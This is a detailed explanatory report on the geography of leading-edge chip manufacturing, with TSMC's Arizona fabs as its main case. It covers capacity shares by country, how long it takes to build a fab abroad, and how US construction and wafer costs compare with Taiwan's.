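# Spreading leading-edge chip manufacturing across countries, and verifying where capacity and chips are

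## What does it take to make a leading-edge chip, and where is it done today?

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon containing transistors, the electronic switches a computer uses to calculate and store data. Logic chips calculate, and memory chips store data. Manufacturers make both in fabs, factories that build chips layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. Leading-edge chips are logic chips made with the newest generations of manufacturing technology in volume production, which in late 2026 means the 3 nm and 2 nm classes. High-end phones and servers use them, as do the latest AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run large AI models.

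Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most leading-edge chips, mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as part of its territory. Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe are paying or pressing firms to build elsewhere, and their progress depends on how quickly a firm can reproduce a leading-edge fab in another country. The location of fabs also matters to people who want international limits on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on such limits. Six would track chips from production onward, and three would send inspectors into fabs. The inspectors would need to know which fabs exist, what each can make and where a given chip came from.

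### From blank wafer to server

Nvidia and AMD design AI accelerators, but neither firm owns a fab. Such companies rely on a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other firms' designs, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington. The foundry turns the design into a set of masks, plates that each hold the pattern for one exposure. It builds the chips on a blank wafer of very pure polished silicon, 300 mm across.

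Chipmakers build a chip in layers by repeating a cycle of steps. In deposition, a machine lays a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor over the whole wafer. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner then projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and a developer washes part of the resist away, leaving the pattern. In etching, a reactive gas removes the film wherever no resist covers it. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean it and measure the result. The early cycles form the transistors, and later ones add a dozen or more layers of metal wiring on top.

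People count the steps differently, from several hundred to about 5,000 in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, an account of TSMC's presentations in 2026. Wafers travel in batches of 25, and a batch waits while the scanner exposes its wafers one at a time, so a wafer spends months in the fab. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) estimates that each wafer uses 2,200 gallons of water and that a large fab draws up to 100 megawatts of electricity.

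Advanced fabs print most layers with deep ultraviolet light at 193 nm, but the finest layers need a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light at 13.5 nm, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. A fab without EUV scanners can still print fine patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra pass costs money and adds another chance of error.

A process node, such as TSMC's N3 or N2, is one generation of a chipmaking process, including the transistor design, the machine settings and the rules that chip designers must follow. The number in a node's name once followed the size of features on the chip. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs with data to September 2025, notes that this link broke down below about 14 to 16 nm because of new transistor shapes and marketing. This affects any statistic that uses a node number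 as its cutoff. For example, Intel's "Intel 7" is a renamed 10 nm process, as Tom's Hardware points out, and at least one industry count of chips "below 10 nm" left it out for that reason.

After the last layer is added, a tester touches fine probes to the contacts of every die, the piece of silicon that will become one chip, to find which dies work. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer up. The share of working dies is called the yield, and it depends heavily on die size. For a wafer of diameter d and dies of area S, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S). If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies without a defect is roughly e^(−SD). A 300 mm wafer holds about 65 accelerator dies of 800 mm² or about 640 phone processors of 100 mm². With an illustrative density of one defect per 10 cm², about 45% of the accelerator dies and 90% of the phone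 processors work, so the wafer yields about 29 working accelerator dies or 580 working phone processors. In practice, firms make many flawed accelerator dies usable by switching off the bad parts, so the gap in yield is smaller than the formula suggests, but it is still large.

For this reason the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers rather than chips. The usual unit is wafer starts per month, which the OECD defines as the most wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of yield or die size. It therefore doesn't show how many working chips a fab produces. The OECD converts all capacity to the equivalent in older 200 mm wafers. Leading-edge fabs use 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the OECD figures below are divided by 2.25 to convert them to 300 mm wafers.

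An accelerator die on its own would spend most of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers put it next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies with vertical wires running through the silicon. TSMC's version of this advanced packaging, called CoWoS, places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired connecting layer, then mounts the assembly on a larger base. One bad part can ruin a package that holds several expensive good ones, so firms test before and after assembly. Manufacturers then mount the finished package on a circuit board with power and network parts, and install the board in a server. For Nvidia's current Vera Rubin systems, this last stage is a large industry of its own. The Global Taiwan Institute counts more than 500 firms in Taiwan that support Nvidia's manufacturing, and over a million components in the new system.

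### Who makes leading-edge logic

Three firms make logic in the 3 nm and 2 nm classes in volume: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The number has been small for years. According to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), two other large foundries, UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries, chose not to invest in competing at the leading edge.

TSMC started its N2 process at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Tom's Hardware infers that capacity will reach around 90,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2026. TSMC has said that N2 capacity in its first year will be 45% above that of the first version of N3, and press reports put the latter at about 60,000 a month at the end of 2023. Those figures imply 87,000 a month for N2, so any error in the older reports carries over to the estimate. N3 runs mainly at Tainan, in a complex that also houses the 5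 nm class. The two share 85% to 90% of their machines, and TSMC is converting lines from the older process to the newer, so 3 nm capacity keeps changing. Revenue gives a firmer picture. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3 nm class brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and the 2 nm class 8%, according to *台積電財報* (黃, 2026), a news report on the company's results.

Intel makes its newest process, 18A, at Fab 52 in Arizona. Outside estimates put the fab's full capacity at about 40,000 wafer starts per month. Intel also runs a 3 nm-class process in Ireland, which reached high volume by late 2025, according to Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, a survey of the industry by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. But these wafers mostly carry Intel's own designs. Outside customers paid $307 million of the foundry arm's $17.8 billion in 2025 revenue, mainly for packaging. An accelerator designer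 that wants a second source therefore cannot count Intel's capacity as available in the way that TSMC's is.

Samsung makes chips for outside customers. It began large-scale production on a 2 nm process in the third quarter of 2025, but Tung reports that its yields are still unstable. It makes most of its leading-edge logic chips in South Korea, and much of its planned 2 nm capacity is in Texas.

Rapidus, a Japanese start-up with heavy state backing, plans to start at 2 nm and has not yet produced chips in volume, so any capacity listed for it is planned. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips and has been trying to bring a 5 nm process into mass production. Export controls keep SMIC from getting EUV scanners, so it has to use repeated exposures with older deep-ultraviolet light. Tung expects this to lower SMIC's yields and raise its costs for as long as it depends on the method.

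The OECD has the broadest count of capacity by country. As of September 2025, Taiwan had capacity for about 690,000 wafer starts per month of logic below 20 nm, the United States about 370,000 and China about 170,000. The American figure is higher than the country's reputation for making almost no advanced chips would suggest, because the 20 nm threshold includes a decade of older processes, including much of what Intel and GlobalFoundries run. Even so, only 48 of the 810 production fabs whose products the OECD could classify can make logic below 20 nm, and nearly all of those make nothing else.

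All such counts are rough estimates, so a difference of a few points between two of them means very little. The OECD buys its data from commercial providers who fill gaps with informed guesses, and it declines to give confidence intervals because there is no observed value to put them around. It thinks its figures for China are probably too low. In March 2025, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market researcher, put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity in 2021 at 71%, as I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* reports. By January 2026, its figure for the same year had changed to about 68%, as Tung shows.

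### What the 90% figure counts

Many writers still state that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, gives "more than 90%" as the share of one company, TSMC. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives over 90% as Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips in its summary, and a few lines later as TSMC's share of the most advanced chips for AI. Neither source describes how the figure was calculated.

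The number has at least two older sources, which measured different things. Boston Consulting Group found that Taiwan held 92% of production of logic below 10 nm in 2019, a figure Statista still circulates. That category was new and narrow. According to the Hoover Institution, less than 5% of the world's chipmaking capacity was below 10 nm that year. In April 2024, the US Commerce Department wrote in an announcement on the website of its standards institute, NIST, that TSMC "manufactures over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips". This figure covers one company rather than Taiwan as a whole, and the announcement, a press release about a subsidy to TSMC, doesn't define "leading-edge" or give a date for the data.

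Later estimates of capacity share are lower. TrendForce reports that Boston Consulting Group's own figures for 2022 were 69% for Taiwan and 31% for South Korea below 10 nm. For 2023, TrendForce's analysts gave Taiwan 68% of capacity at 16/14 nm and below, and nearly 80% at 7 nm and beyond, which they call the EUV generation, according to I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. A forecast for the last quarter of 2025 that Tung reproduces, also with a 16 nm cutoff, gives TSMC 69%, Samsung 21% and Intel 10%. These shares total 100%, so the forecast leaves out SMIC and all other manufacturers.

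These numbers may be consistent with the 90% figure. Capacity is the number of wafers a fab could start, while a share of chips also depends on how much of that capacity is used and how many dies work. Suppose a producer has 80% of capacity and gets twice as many good chips per unit of capacity as its rivals. Its share of good chips is then 160/180, or 89%. TSMC's lead in yield makes a gap like this plausible, but the firms do not publish utilisation or yield by node, and no published count for December 2026 measures Taiwan's share of output in the 3 nm and 2 nm classes. A range of 70% to 90% for Taiwan's share fits the evidence. The upper end is a better guess for working chips that outside customers can buy, and the lower end for installed capacity.

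TSMC's share of production has also begun to differ from Taiwan's, because the chips TSMC makes abroad do not count towards Taiwan's. TSMC has made 4 nm-class chips in volume in Phoenix, Arizona, since late 2024, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from there in 2026, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports. The two shares are still the same for the 3 nm and 2 nm classes, because TSMC does not yet make either in volume outside Taiwan.

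TSMC's share of chipmaking is sometimes overstated. On December 4, 2026, President Trump said that TSMC makes almost 100% of the chips in the world. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026) checked this claim against market data. TSMC had 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint, and that market excludes companies that make their own chips, such as the big memory makers. TrendForce put TSMC's share at a record 72.5% in the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share of revenue is higher than its share of wafers because its advanced wafers cost far more than the ordinary ones that most of the world's fabs make.

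### Memory, packaging and scanners

An accelerator needs more than its logic die, and the other parts are made in different places. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. The first two are South Korean, while Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Wafer counts by country do not separate HBM from other memory. The closest figure is the OECD's for ordinary memory of all kinds, which puts South Korea's capacity at about 2 million wafer starts per month, roughly as much as China and Japan combined. South Korea's share of HBM is certainly higher than that suggests, because much of China's and Japan's capacity is for flash storage and simpler memory. Even if a war in Taiwan left every other country's logic fabs running, accelerators would still depend on South Korea, which faces its own military risks.

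Taiwan's position is stronger in advanced packaging than in logic. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. Tom's Hardware lists 11 advanced packaging plants for TSMC, all in Taiwan. One of them, a converted display factory in Tainan, is expected to pass 40,000 wafers a month in late 2026, according to press reports. TSMC says its CoWoS capacity is growing by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold in total, so capacity figures soon go out of date. TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona was in early construction in 2026. Until that plant or a partner's can do the work, accelerator dies made in Phoenix that need CoWoS have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

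Ordinary packaging and testing is a larger, less demanding business in which China also matters. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, estimates that companies based in Taiwan and China have over 70% of the market for outsourced work. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) similarly reports that the two together have the largest share of the world's capacity by location. Most of this capacity could not assemble an accelerator, so these figures don't show where advanced packaging is done.

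ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. It assembles them in the Netherlands, using mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own subsidiary in California. Despite its large share of chip production, Taiwan makes no EUV scanners, and it imports many other chipmaking machines too. According to Tung, it bought more than $2.3 billion of chipmaking equipment from the United States in the first half of 2025.

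### Location, ownership and control of inputs

A country can "have" leading-edge capacity in the sense that a fab is located there, that a national firm owns the fab, or that the country controls what the fab needs to run. These often go together. The OECD finds that domestic companies own most of the capacity in the five economies with the most wafer capacity, whereas foreign companies built most of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Ireland. A company's nationality can also be hard to assign. STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands and headquartered in Switzerland, and it has fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian.

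At the leading edge the combinations look like this:

| Fab | Stands in | Owner from | Critical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kaohsiung | Taiwan | Taiwan | Process from Taiwan; EUV scanners from the Netherlands; many other machines from the United States and Japan |
| TSMC, Phoenix | United States | Taiwan | Process from Taiwan; the same suppliers of machines |
| Intel, Ireland | Ireland | United States | Process from the United States; EUV scanners from the Netherlands |
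| SMIC, advanced lines | China | China | Own process; older scanners only, with no access to EUV |

A fab's location determines which government can guard, tax, inspect or seize it, and whether a naval blockade of Taiwan could cut it off. Its owner decides which customers get wafers and which process each fab runs. Whoever controls the inputs can slow a fab or stop it from advancing, wherever it is. This has happened to SMIC, which owns its fabs in China but lacks EUV scanners.

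A TSMC fab in Arizona is in a different location but still depends on Taiwan. TSMC develops its processes at a research centre in Taiwan that is planned to hold nearly 7,000 people, and it brings each new node into volume production in Taiwan first. Under current plans, Arizona will stay one to two generations behind. Tung, a Taiwanese diplomat, says the overseas fabs depend heavily on experience carried over from Taiwan. Tung has good reason to stress this, since the government in Taipei has to answer critics who fear that the industry is leaving, but TSMC's own account of its operations is consistent with it. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's large sites share a system that keeps recipes, machine settings and yield controls in step, so that a fix at one site can be applied at all of them. This helps the Arizona fab in normal times, but nobody has tested how long it could maintain its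 yields if it lost contact with Taiwan.

Governments give several reasons for building fabs elsewhere. The most serious is the risk of a war over Taiwan or a blockade of it. The USITC lists relations between China and Taiwan among the vulnerabilities behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the law under which the United States subsidises fabs, and members of Congress spoke openly of military conflict. Governments also worry about coercion short of war, since whoever can interrupt a chokepoint can extract concessions for leaving it open, and lawmakers cited trade frictions alongside military conflict. A third reason is to build up domestic industry. Announcing TSMC's subsidy in 2024 on the NIST website, President Biden recalled that the American share of world capacity had fallen from nearly 40% to close to 10%. When TSMC raised its American plans in July 2026 to $265 billion and 12 fabs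 and packaging plants, by NIST's count, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised tens of thousands of jobs and said the deal would "bring advanced semiconductor manufacturing back to America" (Evertiq, 2026). A new plant brings jobs whoever owns it, but to get through a long blockade a country would also need packaging, memory, spare parts and engineers that do not depend on Taiwan.

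## How long does it take to get a leading-edge fab working abroad?

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years later. This is the best-documented case of a foundry taking an advanced process to another continent. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years, with "no shortcuts", but he was counting from the start of research on a new process such as A14, the successor to N2. A fab abroad usually copies a process that already works at home, so the firm skips the research. It still has to find a site, build the fab, install the machines and get customers to approve the chips.

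### From an empty site to full output

The work starts with land and permits. A site needs hundreds of acres of vibration-free ground, steady power, about five million gallons of water a day, and an international airport and skilled workers nearby, according to VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. TSMC bought 1,129 acres in Phoenix seven months after announcing the project and started building four months later, in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*. In the United States, a chipmaker also needs federal and local environmental permits, which CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* calls time-consuming and expensive to obtain. Permits can be the last thing holding up construction, and the title of Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory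 Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* indicates that this was the case for the company's third Arizona fab.

The building shell comes next. TSMC's contractors finished the structure of the first fab in July 2022, after 15 months. Inside it they build the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and humidity, along with the pipes, ducts and power lines that serve it. Once these systems are in, engineers check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before bringing in production machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* (2025). This stage took about five months at the first fab.

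During tool move-in, installers put the production machines into the finished building. Most machines take between hours and days to install and tune, but lithography scanners take much longer. VerWey cites ASML as saying that one EUV scanner travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Tom's Hardware estimates that it takes months to install a first group of machines, get them working together and start production in small volumes.

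Engineers then have to qualify the process, which means showing that the new line makes the same transistors and wiring as the line they are copying, with an acceptable yield. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* cites a Nikkei report that qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year after the machines are in place, and longer for advanced chips. Extra staff can shorten this only so much, because a wafer spends months in the fab and engineers have to wait that long to see the full effect of a change. They can test part of the sequence on separate wafers in the meantime, but they need complete runs before they can trust the line.

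Customers do their own checks, even on a design that TSMC already makes in Taiwan, because small differences between production lines can affect a chip's speed, power use or lifespan. GeekRadar reports that AMD, for example, has tested and validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix. Firms rarely publish how long these checks, known as customer qualification, take. One pass through the fab takes months, and packaging and stress tests follow, so half a year is a reasonable guess for a design that already works elsewhere.

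The last stage is the ramp, when a fab raises output and yield to their planned levels. Even in a chipmaker's home country, this takes a year or more after volume production starts. TSMC started volume production of N2 in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the process brought in too little to appear in the company's breakdown of wafer revenue for the next quarter. N2 made up 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double again in 2027.

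Many of these stages can overlap. A firm can order machines and train engineers while the building goes up, and engineers can start qualifying the process on the first machines while installers bring in the rest. Customers can design their chips and test them in the parent fab before the new one opens. On a large site, one fab can ramp up production while builders work on the next. Other steps have a fixed order. Builders cannot start before the permits arrive, and installers cannot bring production machines into the cleanroom until it is stable. Engineers cannot run a complete wafer until they have at least one working machine for every step, so a line with 95% of its machine types installed makes no chips.

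### The record from 1990 to 2020

VerWey's study gives the best historical baseline. VerWey used World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to find 635 greenfield fabs (those on new sites) that began construction in 1990 or later and were in production by December 2020. These fabs took an average of 682 days, or a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

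The regional averages were 584 days in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 690 in Europe and the Middle East, 701 in China, 736 in the Americas and 781 in Southeast Asia. The five-month gap between Japan and the Americas is smaller than the change over time in the United States, where the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when it built 95 fabs. Taiwan's average in the 2010s was 642 days.

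VerWey partly blames American permitting, but this measure is a poor test of that claim. It starts when construction begins, so it leaves out the site search, the design work and every permit a firm needs before breaking ground. Permits could lengthen the measured time only if they delayed later work, as permits for chemicals and gases sometimes do. The measure also leaves out the ramp, because it ends when production begins.

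The sample is also limited as a guide to leading-edge fabs because it covers fabs of every kind, most of them much simpler than a 3 nm fab, and excludes expansions of existing sites, which is how TSMC and Samsung often add capacity. Fab size also affects comparisons between regions. Among fabs with at least 100,000 wafer starts per month, Taiwan's averaged 731 days, almost the same as the average for all fabs in the Americas. There were only four of them, though, and the United States built none that large.

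Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, measures the time from permits and design to the first wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's figures as about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, and TechSpot gives its figure for Europe as 34 months. VerWey's American average for the 2010s is about 30 months. Eight months for permits and design would explain the difference from Exyte's American figure, although the samples differ. Exyte attributes Taiwan's speed to quicker permits, construction around the clock and experience. Its example from Taiwan is a single very large fab with an American owner, so "twice as long" is only a rule of thumb.

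TSMC's first Arizona fab was slow by either standard. It took 42 to 44 months from the start of construction to volume production, about a year longer than VerWey's average for fabs built in the United States in the 2010s. Part of the difference is that VerWey measures to first production, which comes before volume production. The Arizona fab was also far more complicated than most in VerWey's sample.

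### TSMC in Arizona, fab by fab

TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona began with a single fab. The table gives the known dates for the parts already under way.

| Plant | Process | Construction began | Structure finished | Tool move-in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | April 2021 | July 2022 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Late 2022 | 2025 | Second half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) |
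| Third fab | N2 and A16 | April 2025 | Not yet | September 2027 (press report) | By the end of the decade (target) |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Early work in 2026 | Not yet | — | — |
| Fifth fab | More advanced than A16 | December 4, 2026 | Not yet | — | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | April 2026 | Not yet | — | Before 2029 (target) |

**The first fab.** TSMC originally aimed to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it moved the start to 2025, saying it had too few workers with the skills to install the machines, which local unions disputed. TSMC reached high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, ahead of the target of the first half of 2025 that NIST had listed.

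The structure went up quickly, and the first machines arrived 20 months after construction began. TSMC spent the next two years installing machines, qualifying the process and preparing for volume production, which fits its explanation that installation was the problem. The arrival date only roughly separates construction from installation, because TSMC held a ceremony around the first machines, from suppliers such as ASML and Applied Materials, and most of the equipment would have come later. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* describes a "challenging start" after which TSMC changed its approach to building in the United States.

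TSMC says the yield in Phoenix is comparable to the yield at its fabs in Taiwan. It doesn't publish the figures, but Apple and AMD have kept adding products there, which they would be unlikely to do if the yield were poor. TSMC also started with products that were easy to make. The encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona* lists the iPhone 15's main processor as an early product, and TSMC had already made that chip in large numbers in Taiwan.

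**The second fab.** TSMC often describes this fab as ahead of schedule; it is several months ahead of the 2024 plan but about a year behind the original one. In December 2022 the company planned to start 3 nm production in Arizona in 2026. By 2024 the target had become 2028. In January 2026, on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027. In October he narrowed it to the third quarter, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on that month's call.

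Press reports, by contrast, gave progressively later dates for the machines. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin construction on 3rd fab in Arizona in mid-2025* said they would arrive at the end of the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) cited a forecast that installation would be complete by the second quarter. Nikkei's sources expected installation to begin in the third quarter, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, said the fourth. By the October call, installation was under way.

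If TSMC meets its latest target, it will have gone from the first machines to volume production in roughly a year, half the time it took at the first fab. This is plausible because the company now has experienced crews in Phoenix and N3 will be almost five years old. But a year is quick by Nikkei's estimate for advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware expects only limited volumes in 2027, so substantial 3 nm output from Arizona is more likely in 2028.

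TSMC began building the third fab in April 2025 and has promised production by the end of the decade. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gives a range of 2028 to 2030 for completion. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that machines would arrive later that year, but TSMC's transcript gives that date for the second fab. Chen's later report puts their arrival at the third fab in September 2027. The other two fabs took, or are expected to take, one to two years to go from machine arrival to volume production. At that pace, the third would reach volume production between late 2028 and late 2029.

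That schedule allows 29 months between the start of construction and the first machines, compared with 20 at the first fab. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* relayed reports in 2025 of a faster pace, but so far the third fab is not on course to match it. A company can also slow construction on purpose, so these intervals don't measure how fast it could build.

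**The fourth and fifth fabs.** TSMC was applying for permits for its fourth fab in January 2026 and had started initial work by April. It broke ground on the fifth on December 4. TrendForce reports that the fourth will make N2 and A16 and the fifth something more advanced. AMD says it plans to use A14 in Arizona, but neither AMD nor TSMC has given a year. Asked by an analyst in July about the timetable for the enlarged plan, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation". TSMC also has a team in Texas evaluating possible sites, so any fab there is at the very first stage.

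**Packaging.** TSMC applied for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant and its fourth fab there at the same time, and broke ground on the packaging plant within about three months. In Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), TSMC executive Kevin Zhang says the goal is to have both CoWoS and 3D stacking there before 2029. A year earlier, New Electronics had reported that the plant would focus on stacking and that CoWoS would stay in Taiwan. Under the current plan, the second fab could be making 3 nm dies for a year or more before TSMC can package an accelerator nearby.

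### Is Arizona catching up with Taiwan?

TSMC starts every process in Taiwan, so the lag for each node is the time between first volume production there and in Arizona.

| Process | First volume in Taiwan | First volume in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | Around the start of 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 2¾ years |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | About 4¾ years |
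| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | During 2029 (estimate) | 3¼ to 4 years |
| A14 | 2028 (target) | No date | Unknown |

Only the N4 figure measures a lag that has already occurred, and it understates how far Arizona was behind, because N4 is a refined version of N5, which TSMC began making in volume in 2020. Counting from then, the lag for the 5 nm class was about four and a half years. Measured the same way, the lag should be about the same for the 3 nm class and six months to a year or so shorter for the 2 nm class.

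The fall in the lag depends on N2 starting in Phoenix in 2029, the year that *TSMC Arizona* gives. If Chen's date for the machines is right and the third fab needs only a year after that, the lag could be about three years. If "the end of the decade" means the end of 2030, the lag will be five years. The evidence so far supports a lag of three to five years but doesn't prove a trend.

The lag is also partly a choice. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because production has to work closely with research. Taiwan's rule on exporting technology also favors keeping the newest node there. The second fab's structure stood finished for about a year before TSMC moved production machines in, when the company could decide how urgently it wanted American 3 nm capacity. A firm in a greater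 hurry could probably cut the N3 lag by a year, though it would still face the installation and qualification that took so long at the first fab.

TSMC's schedules for Taiwan are shorter, at least when it extends a site that already runs the same process. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. The equivalent period for the first Arizona fab was about 54 months, though TSMC may have started work in Tainan before the announcement. A new process takes longer even in Taiwan. AnySilicon's *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm “A14” Fab on November 5* (2025) reports plans to start building the first A14 fab in Taichung in November 2025. Volume production in 2028 would come two to three years after that.

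Taiwan will move to newer processes while Arizona catches up. In 2027, when Phoenix should get N3, TSMC plans to begin risk production of A14, which means making early wafers before the process is fully proven. By 2029, when N2 may arrive in Phoenix, A14 should have been in volume production in Taiwan for a year, and TSMC plans to add two improved versions.

### Why a finished building says little about output

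The number and type of machines in a fab determine how many wafers it can process, so two identical buildings can have very different capacities. Politicians and companies often present a completed fab as capacity, but its owner can leave it half empty until customers want more chips. VerWey estimates that the shell accounts for only 20% to 40% of a new fab's capital cost. Most of the rest is spent on machines.

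Announced capacity is what a firm says it will build, installed capacity is what the machines in place could process, and qualified capacity is the part of installed capacity that customers have approved for production. In December 2026, TSMC's announced capacity in Arizona covers at least six logic fabs. Its installed capacity consists of the first fab and a growing part of the second. Only the first fab has qualified capacity, and it makes N4, two generations behind N2, the newest process TSMC runs in volume in Taiwan.

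## What does spreading fabs cost, and who pays?

International Business Strategies, a consultancy, estimated in 2023 that a 3 nm fab with capacity for about 50,000 wafer starts per month costs about $20 billion, and a 2 nm fab of the same size about $28 billion. TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona implies similar costs. It covers a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants, at an average of about $22 billion each, and the fabs must cost more than that because packaging plants are cheaper.

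Machines cost roughly the same everywhere because the same few suppliers sell to every country. Most of the extra capital cost of a fab abroad therefore comes from the building and its utilities (power, purified water, gases and exhaust treatment), which local contractors build. Exyte, the engineering company cited above, puts construction in the United States at about twice the cost in Taiwan, but Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in January 2023 that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much. At the time, TSMC was building its first Arizona fab with contractors who had never built one for the company.

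Suppose a 3 nm fab in Taiwan needs $15 billion of machines and $5 billion of buildings and utilities. Suppose also that its owner spreads the cost of the machines over five years and the cost of the buildings over twenty. The resulting yearly charge is called depreciation.

| | Taiwan | US, building at 2 times the cost | US, building at 4.5 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
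| Building and utilities | $5 billion | $10 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $25 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Depreciation per year | $3.25 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Depreciation per wafer, at 50,000 a month | $5,400 | $5,800 | $6,900 |

The American fab costs 25% to 88% more to build, but depreciation per wafer is only 8% to 27% higher, because the building lasts much longer than the machines. How full the fab is matters more. At half its planned output, an American fab at the low end of that construction cost range would have about $11,700 of depreciation per wafer, more than twice that of a full fab in Taiwan. A new fab can therefore look very expensive while production is ramping up and fairly competitive a few years later.

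### How much more does an American wafer cost?

Published estimates of the extra cost of chipmaking outside Taiwan measure different things and range from less than 10% to 50%. The lowest comes from TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips and how they are made, and the highest from Morris Chang, TSMC's founder. Boston Consulting Group, working with the Semiconductor Industry Association, and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, gave figures in between.

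| Estimate | US compared with Taiwan | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 2020 | About 30% more | Building and running a new fab for ten years, after government incentives |
| Morris Chang, 2022 | 50% more | Making chips at an older TSMC plant in Washington State |
| TechInsights, 2025 | Less than 10% more | Processing a wafer in Arizona |
| Lisa Su, 2025 | 5% to 20% more | What AMD pays for chips from Arizona |

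Chang's figure comes from real accounts kept over decades, but the plant dates from the 1990s and makes older kinds of chips. Labour is a larger share of the cost there than in a fab with EUV scanners. In TechInsights' model, labour makes up less than 2% of the cost of a leading-edge wafer and equipment more than two-thirds.

Boston Consulting Group attributed 40% to 70% of its 30% cost gap to the larger incentives that Asian governments paid at the time. Without that difference in incentives, the American fab would have cost about 9% to 18% more, which is closer to the later findings. Su's range is for prices, so it includes any profit TSMC chose to give up or add.

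A reasonable estimate of the extra cost per wafer at a mature American fab running near capacity is 10% to 20%. Nobody can yet check this estimate for 3 nm-class chips because TSMC has not started making them in Arizona.

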